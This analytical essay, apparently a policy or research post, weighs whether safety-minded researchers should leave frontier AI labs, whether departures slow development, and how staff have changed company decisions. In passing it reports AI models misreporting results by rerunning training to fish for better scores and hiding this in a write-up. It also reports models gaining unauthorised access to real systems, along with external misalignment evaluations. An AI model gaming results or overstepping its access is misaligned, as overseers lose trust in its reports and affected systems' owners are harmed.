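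Coxon ended his thread by urging lab researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, and to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down. Nolan read this as a call for other employees to follow Coxon's lead, but someone could do what Coxon urged without resigning. Coxon told TIME that, at a minimum, the leading companies should agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. He also wrote in the thread that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

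### Why taking part might be wrong

Suppose a structural engineer thinks a new block of flats has a one in ten chance of collapsing. Most people would say she shouldn't approve the plans, even if the developer could easily find someone else to approve them. Her refusal might not save anyone, but approving the plans would help expose the residents to a danger they never agreed to. By the same principle, a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% shouldn't help build superintelligence. Williams's doubts about George's job rest on the same idea.

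The principle can't forbid every risk, or nobody could study dangerous viruses to make vaccines. But 10% is far above what other industries accept. American regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core below about one in 10,000 per year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade averages more than 1% per year, which is at least a hundred times as high, and for a much worse accident. The principle would allow someone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a million to build it, but Hubinger would need another argument.

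A separate objection is about who gets to decide. Coxon called the race to superintelligence a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", referring to the office messaging app. This objection applies even if the gamble is a good one. A trustee who secretly bets a client's savings has done wrong even if the bet pays off, because the money belonged to someone else. Bostrom's calculations of how many years of life people stand to gain therefore don't answer this objection.

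Defenders of a careful lab can reply that its rivals would impose the risk anyway, and that the lab only reduces it. But if the lab also speeds up the race, it adds risk of its own without anyone's permission. This objection would be weaker against a project that an elected government had approved, although people in other countries would still have had no say.

Safety work inside a lab may also make the race look more acceptable than it is. The Catholic author Luke Burgis declined an invitation to join a group of religious thinkers Anthropic was consulting about Claude's moral character. 经叔 reports that Burgis had begun to suspect the company wanted moral credibility for a direction it had already chosen. Several attendees told the New York Times that they left without knowing how their advice would affect the company's decisions.

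Safety researchers face a larger version of this problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that frontier AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that safety staff can lower it to 15%, and that a strict law would lower it to 5% with or without them. If labs without safety staff looked reckless enough to give the law a 50% chance of passing, the overall risk would be 12.5%. If the safety staff reassured politicians and the law's chance fell to 20%, the overall risk would be 13%, and their work would have done slightly more harm than good.

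In this example, though, the staff would have to cut the law's chances by more than half to do any net harm. Staff can also make a law more likely. When Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone, people paid attention because he leads alignment science at Anthropic.

### Bengio's letter

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He accepts that those who stay have real reasons, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks, and says he isn't judging them. He asks them to consider honestly whether they should belong to a project that could bring humanity closer to disaster, and admits that he once played down such warnings himself.

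The letter's headline is blunter than this request, but the two are compatible, because someone can believe a friend should resign without thinking the friend is a bad person for staying.

Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't doing enough to slow the race, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time either. When he briefed the UN Security Council, Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his, but he thinks the heads of the big labs don't act as if they believe they have a choice.

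Those who keep building AI argue that the United States must develop AI that can recursively improve itself before China does, and each American company thinks that it alone would use the technology morally. Bengio rejects both claims because he thinks no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely.

This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that the winner will be in control. It doesn't quite defeat the case for a careful lab, because one unprepared lab can be less dangerous than another. If one carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and the other 25%, neither should be building superintelligence, but it still matters which builds it first. Bengio would have to show that the careful lab's effect on the race outweighs its lower risk.

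Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that it lacks time "and people like you". Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in the month he wrote. His conflict of interest is milder than a lab executive's because he has no shareholders, but founders can overrate their own projects for reasons other than money. He says he is more confident than ever that people will keep control of AI, and the labs' staff could fairly ask him for the same evidence he asks of them. Readers can still accept his arguments for leaving even if they doubt that LawZero will succeed.

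### Losing faith in the leaders

Most of the people New York magazine interviewed knew about the dangers before they joined, and some joined because of them. According to 经叔, what changed was their trust in the companies and the people running them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, calls the labs' reasoning a "moral debt". The labs plan to gather power and credibility now and use them later to do good, for example by promoting sensible regulation. But they gather power by advancing the technology they consider dangerous, and they can always put off doing the good they planned as long as competitors keep going. Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI from inside. He found that its leaders were very good at listening to everyone and agreeing, but then did nothing.

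Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, partly on a team that studied how to keep AI smarter than humans obedient to them. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He says that OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and so had to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks and so needed to see its competitors as evil. Both attitudes led the companies to keep building AI.

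David Robinson, who was not one of the eight, left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier releases. In The Atlantic, he argued that labs should run like nuclear plants, which have enough protection that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI instead tended to release a model, find the problems and then fix them. Robinson and his colleagues were so busy with each release that they had little time to consider deeper changes.

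These are the recollections of people who left, so they can't show how common such distrust is among those who stayed. But Kokotajlo, Wu and Robinson had different jobs, and all three describe companies that took their concerns seriously without changing direction.

| Who left | Company and date | Main stated reason | What they did or planned next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | To speak freely about AI's dangers | Warned the public |
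| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost hope that it would act responsibly | Founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | Joined Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "Interconnected crises" and pressure on his values | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | A race to self-improving AI that nobody controls | Hoped to explain to the public what is coming |

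Even people who fear a catastrophe may leave for another reason. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or severely harm humanity at 70%, according to the New York Post (2024), but he resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to deal with that risk.

Other departures had little to do with extinction. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, and two co-founders of xAI simply posted friendly farewells. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* nevertheless describes ethical concern as common to these three resignations and Sharma's, all from the same week. Pamela Mishkin, one of the eight in New York magazine, led economic research at OpenAI and worries mainly about how painful the loss of jobs will be. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how many people think AI might kill everyone.

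### Quitting, refusing and never joining

Someone who quits quietly withdraws their labour but does little else. The public doesn't learn why they left, and colleagues may assume they found a better job. OpenAI used to encourage this silence. When Kokotajlo left, the company told him he could keep his vested shares only if he agreed not to disparage it. He refused to sign but kept the shares in the end.

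Quitting in public can inform people, but only if the person explains what is wrong. Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so he presumably had a lot to tell. But Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, describes Sharma's letter as full of poetry, with a warning of a world "in peril". Robinson's description of how OpenAI releases its models would be much more useful to a regulator.

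People who quit publicly also face scrutiny of their motives. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) replies that anyone leaving with a message would brief the press, and that it matters more that current employees confirmed what Coxon wrote. Some sceptics also claimed that he had been at Anthropic for only six weeks, but New York magazine reports that he joined in May, which fits the four months he gave Axios.

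Researchers can also stay and refuse particular projects, such as training a more capable model. They keep their salary and their access, but the lab can give the project to a colleague the next day, so a single refusal achieves even less than a resignation. Refusing works better when many people do it together or when the person refusing has rare skills.

Objecting from inside a company may also be riskier than it looks. In October 2026, three former OpenAI employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that the company had fired them on pretexts for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI told NPR that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but the dispute could still make other employees more cautious about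 speaking out.

People who never join a lab give up the least, because they have no shares or workplace friendships to lose. Their refusal is also the hardest to notice. Amodei asks Anthropic's recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and someone who turns down every frontier lab could do the same.

### How those who stay reply

Coxon's former colleagues mostly didn't dispute his facts. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic was trying its best. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", a day after publishing a plan to pace AI development. paddo objects that Amodei accepted only Coxon's description of the problem. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

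OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that people will need more powerful AI to make later systems safe. If he is right, researchers who leave frontier labs are leaving the places where that AI will be built. But the same AI would also speed up the capabilities research that worries them, so this is a good reason to stay only if it helps safety work more.

The colleagues Coxon talked to before leaving seldom defended the race. He told TIME that they accepted it with "almost resignation" and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. He told New York magazine that staying is also a way of coping with powerlessness, because people feel a little safer when they can watch the next model being trained. Kokotajlo remembers a researcher asking who would protect him now that he had left.

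A better defence changes the engineer example. Suppose the developer will build the flats with or without her, and she can cut the chance of collapse from 10% to 5% by adding steel. Many people would then think she may take the job, and some would think she should. They would think differently if the developer also wanted her to add ten more floors. Safety researchers who stay can claim that their work is like adding steel. Coxon's work was more like adding floors, as is that of most people who work on capabilities, so they need another argument, such as that their own lab has to win.

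Leaving a lab also doesn't always mean refusing to build AI. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, which earlier OpenAI researchers had founded over similar safety concerns, according to The Decoder. Ilya Sutskever left to found another competitor, Safe Superintelligence. If Coxon is right about the race, these departures may have made it worse, though Leike kept working on alignment.

Others have moved to work that adds little to the race. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, founded AVERI, an organisation for independent audits of AI companies, because he doesn't think they should audit themselves. Kokotajlo's forecasts inspired Coxon's plans. Sharma's poetry won't raise the risk of extinction, though it probably won't lower it either. Audits and forecasts do little to lower it unless companies or governments act on them, and nobody can measure how much they help.

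## Would AI development slow if researchers left?

One resignation almost certainly won't slow AI by a detectable amount. If a few dozen senior researchers left the same lab, its next models would probably come out later. The evidence for both of these judgements is thin. A lab that lost most of its staff would barely function for a while, though the best evidence for this is a walkout that was threatened but didn't happen.

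### One researcher

Labs clearly believe that some individuals matter. Sun told 80,000 Hours that labs offer $100 million pay packages because so few people have that much influence over frontier AI. The ability to lead a large training run must be especially rare, since only a handful of companies can afford one, but no lab seems to have published how many of its staff could lead one.

A job offer reflects what a researcher is worth to one company, though, and much of that value may come from helping it beat its rivals. Suppose the first lab to build superintelligence would earn $1 trillion. A researcher who raised a lab's chance of winning by only 0.01 percentage points would then be worth $100 million to it. If a rival hired the same researcher, the two labs' odds of winning would change, but superintelligence might arrive on the same date. High offers are good evidence that labs compete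 fiercely for a few people, but only weak evidence that the whole field would slow without them.

Labs also replace people quickly. According to 宁's figures, Meta hired almost as many research scientists in a year as it lost. If doctoral students are leaving early for lab jobs, as Sun heard, junior posts won't stay empty for long. This doesn't show that the new hires are as good as the people they replace, and a new graduate can't take over a training run. The evidence is consistent with an ordinary engineer's departure causing no noticeable delay, but it is too limited to show whether losing one of the rarest researchers would set a lab back by a day or a month.

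### A few dozen senior people

Around the end of 2020, Amodei and several other senior people who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. OpenAI had released GPT-3 about 16 months after GPT-2, but it took another 33 months to release GPT-4. The departures may have contributed to the longer wait, but GPT-4 also needed a much larger training run and months of testing. Meanwhile, Anthropic's founders used their skills to build a competitor, and the company released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4. The departures may therefore have sped up the field as a whole, even if they slowed OpenAI.

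Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers, which is the main reason to expect only a modest delay. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that research progress at large scale is "mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. On this view, breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a model bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

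OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the lab's use of its chips changed when work on its main project suddenly became difficult. On 7 August, OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on Astra. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Use on other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If a team left, other researchers would probably use its chips too.

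A company can keep its chips busy and still make little progress if its remaining researchers run less promising experiments. OpenAI also describes model development as a series of steps, from designing an improvement to adding it to the main training run, and says a failure at any step can hold up the rest. A few dozen departures might therefore do little damage if spread across the company, but a great deal if they all came from the team responsible for one step. I'd expect losing that many people from one team to delay development by months, but nobody has measured such a delay.

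### Most of a lab's staff

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

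This is strong evidence that a lab can't defy nearly all of its staff when they act together. But the staff used their power to restore a chief executive, and their letter contained no request to slow AI down. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, so they could have carried on building AI there if the board had held out. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. People who refused to build frontier AI at all would have no such job offer, and refusing would put their shares at risk rather than protect them.

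Researchers would also find it harder to organize a mass departure now than in 2023, when about 91% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to quit. Only about 3% of the company's much larger staff had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the evening of its launch, and that letter didn't threaten a walkout.

If 91% of a lab's researchers left, its computing power would only partly make up for their absence. If a lab's speed is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by its computing power, losing half the researchers would make it 29% slower, and losing 91% would make it 70% slower. The actual slowdown could be greater, because the remaining 9% might not include anyone who knew how to do some essential jobs. For the whole field to slow by nearly as much, the researchers who left would also have to stay away from every other frontier lab.

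### How much of the research AI can do

AI systems may soon be able to replace some of the people who leave. OpenAI says its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work by mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent thought AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company suspects the true figure was lower.

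These companies have a product to sell, and hours of agent work are a poor measure of progress. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. They also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

An outside experiment offers firmer evidence, though only about one kind of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If every research task were like this one, a lab could make up for losing 45% of its staff by upgrading its model. But speeding up code is one of the things AI does best, because a computer can check each attempt.

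Inventing new methods is much harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The group asked two models to invent a method for post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned general abilities. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

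Epoch measured the share of SDPO's improvement that each model achieved. For example, if SDPO raised a test score from 50 to 60, a method that raised it to 51.5 would get 15%. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and it seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

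Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its repeats in its write-up. Epoch's staff caught this by checking the work, which a lab would struggle to do if its experienced researchers had left.

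The test doesn't prove that AI is far behind a typical researcher, because it covers a single invention that had already succeeded. Many people given the same chips and the same task would presumably also fail to match SDPO. Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but still fell short of the original paper's result, and Owen and Bye think it mostly remembered SDPO from its training data.

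Anthropic got a different result in April 2026, when it asked AI agents how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

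AI can therefore outperform skilled people on some research problems and still be unable to run a lab without them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Such findings may soon be out of date, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

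### What followed Coxon's post

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 probably mattered far more as a warning than as a loss of labour. According to Axios, his post drew more than 110 million views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in two days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

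Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan saying it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and introduced it later that month, but it hasn't become law.

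Coxon's post prompted many messages inside Anthropic, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Joe Benton, a safety researcher at the company, publicly called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks also backed it. According to Axios, Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". If so, the resignation's effect depended partly on people who had stayed at Anthropic.

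Coxon's timing also helped. His post came soon after the July break-ins, two days after OpenAI's chief scientist urged the industry to slow down, and on the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Americans were already turning against data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building them rapidly wasn't a good thing. Lichtenberg suggests that a receptive audience made it easier for a "cascade" to start, in which people adopt a belief because many others seem to hold it. The size of the reaction is therefore not evidence that Coxon's warning was more accurate than earlier ones.

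| What happened after the post | Other likely causes | Coxon's probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues publicly stated their fears | Few, since they were replying to the post | Large |
| Lawmakers called for action | The July break-ins and anger about data centres | Large on the timing, uncertain on the policy |
| Sanders introduced a ban | Sanders was already working on legislation | Small |
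| Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board the next day | Boards rarely choose a member overnight | Little or none |
| OpenAI halted training later in September | A research model had reached the internet | Little or none |

Local opposition to data centres may have slowed AI development more than any researcher's resignation has. It blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Developers can build some of them elsewhere, but a lab can't train a model on new chips without a data centre to house them.

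It is unclear whether Coxon persuaded any colleagues to quit. Shaya Zarkesh and David Robinson left their labs at around the same time, but each gave reasons based on their own years at the company. A lab with 2,000 employees and a yearly turnover of 10% loses about 17 people in an ordinary month, so even a dozen resignations after the post would be weak evidence of its influence unless the people leaving said why.

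### Why researchers' leverage may not last

Labs could answer much of the question from their own records. They could compare the planned and actual finishing dates of projects that unexpectedly lost a leader with those of similar projects whose leader stayed. The departures would have to be unexpected because people often leave projects that are already going badly, so the delay may have caused the resignation. Someone would also have to check whether the people who left then sped up a rival's work. Outsiders can't do this well without the labs' internal schedules.

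The answer may also change as AI takes over more of the work. Suppose a researcher spends 100 days on a project: 90 coding and running experiments, and 10 choosing the experiments and judging the results. If AI can do the coding and run the experiments almost instantly, the researcher finishes a project every 10 days, and the lab loses ten times as much output when that person leaves. For a while, then, automation gives the remaining researchers more bargaining power. A lab that lost half of them would produce half as much, but still five times what it produced before AI.

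Once AI can also do the last 10 days' work, the lab no longer needs the researcher. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Other limits could still slow progress, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* mentions computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments. But researchers don't control the supply of either, so they couldn't slow AI by withholding it. Anyone who plans to stay until the danger is obvious and then refuse to help may find that refusing no longer slows the lab.

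## Have insiders changed what the companies do?

Worried researchers who stay at a lab often hope to change its decisions. Since 2018, employees and safety-minded executives have changed several important ones, mostly about who may use the technology, what a company tells the public and how it tests its models. They have slowed development less often, and companies have since reversed some of the changes.

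### Google and the military

In March 2018, news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. A dozen resigned, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*. In early June, Google executives told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract.

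The employees won only part of what they wanted. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on Maven until March 2019 and hadn't ruled out other military contracts involving AI. But Google also published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The staff protest is the best explanation for both the decision to leave Maven and the principles. The Pentagon wanted the work to continue, and The Intercept (2019) notes that other large technology companies had sought the project, so Google had little commercial reason to leave. Bad publicity probably contributed, though much of it came from the protest.

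Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that this was a few weeks after the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when it leaked, and that about 1,000 had signed by early May. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military, and kept the contract.

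Roughly one Google employee in 20 signed the 2018 letter, but only about one in 200 signed the later one. The number of signatures fell by about three-quarters, while the company more than doubled in size. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs have weakened tech workers, and that Google made it harder to organise by shutting down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. According to a Google DeepMind researcher, many staff didn't know about the 2026 deal.

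The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google, and Palantir became the project's main software supplier. Google's withdrawal was still a success for people who didn't want to work on weapons themselves. Someone trying to prevent extinction needs more than one company's withdrawal, because a superintelligence from another lab would be just as dangerous.

### The computing power OpenAI promised

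In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. OpenAI publicly promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said it never received anything close to that amount. Executives routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips.

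One source said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The promise would also have mattered less as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's computing power grew fivefold, a fifth of the original amount would be 4% of the new total.

The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources told Kahn the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the staff revolted. Another source said it had existed from the beginning. Sutskever didn't return to work after the revolt, so the team lost the only member with enough political standing to argue for its share. He and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people and reassigned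 those who remained.

This case counts heavily against the argument that insiders can influence companies. The team had a public promise, a co-founder in charge and a task that OpenAI had called vital, but it couldn't get the chips. Fortune (2024) reported that other safety researchers left in the following months, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

OpenAI still employs people who work on safety, and in September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. It is less clear how much independence its safety staff have. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety.

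### Permission to speak

Staff had more success when they wanted the freedom to criticise OpenAI. The agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign also forbade former employees to mention its non-disparagement clause, and OpenAI could take back the vested shares of anyone who broke it. After Vox reported these terms in May 2024, Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed". OpenAI soon told former employees that it wouldn't hold them to it. The change probably required both information from insiders and pressure from the press.

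In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

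California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives some frontier lab employees legal protection when they report catastrophic risks. The signatories can claim some credit for this, as can legislators and advocacy groups. In an October 2026 exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic also played a key role in the law and had argued for a stronger version. Getting a law passed may be the most durable kind of inside influence, since companies can't withdraw laws as they can their own pledges.

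The freedom to criticise a former employer doesn't guarantee that research gets published. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because it had tightened limits on what he could say in his published work, according to Fortune (2024). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that the company had also become "more guarded" about economic research with negative findings, and that at least two employees had quit over it. Three people also say that OpenAI fired them in 2026 for speaking out.

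### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Limiting use to lawful purposes offers less protection than it seems to. Legal experts told Nolan that the law already lets the government buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

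Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. OpenAI, xAI and Google all signed deals with the Pentagon anyway, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. In May Anthropic was still challenging the label in court.

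Anthropic hadn't given in by then, and outside pressure can't explain its refusal, because the government was pressing it to comply. But the decision came from the company's leaders rather than from staff pressure, so it is better evidence for founding or running a careful lab than for taking a junior job at one. The Pentagon could also still get frontier AI from rivals that were willing to supply it.

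OpenAI's staff may have had some effect after the company signed a contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and the deal led employees to protest, at least one senior person to resign and customers to boycott ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, whereas Google's contained no such guarantee.

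Google's staff also protested, but their protest drew much less public attention and the company didn't back down. This suggests that OpenAI's customers mattered at least as much as its employees, though it's hard to be sure with only two companies to compare.

### Evaluators with desks at the labs

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. By mid-October, six people from METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit, were working inside Anthropic. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

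Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable for decisions it can't fully explain in public because some of the evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require some redactions. The table compares these terms with those of two OpenAI pilots, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

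| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models |

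Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is a serious limit because models can do harm before release. The full findings will at least go to the board committee that Paul Christiano sits on.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. It also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these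 relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

This is decent evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top", since OpenAI promised almost immediately to copy a rival's safety practice. But OpenAI adopted a weaker version and had other reasons to act. Its models had broken into other companies' systems in July, and both companies had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

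Working with evaluators has already helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

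METR has also criticised the company's arguments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low in July 2026, but said this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR wrote this short review before it had employee-like access, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

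That finding is awkward for safety researchers who justify staying by saying their work reduces the risk. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, it could rise as models improve, unless safety work improves at least as quickly. The researchers can answer that they are preparing for those later models.

With deeper access, METR learned more but couldn't publish all of it. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the redacted details could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate worry, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the analysis.

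A companion work, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to NPR, the assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work led to calls for new regulation, so evaluators may influence lawmakers even when they can't tell a lab what to do.

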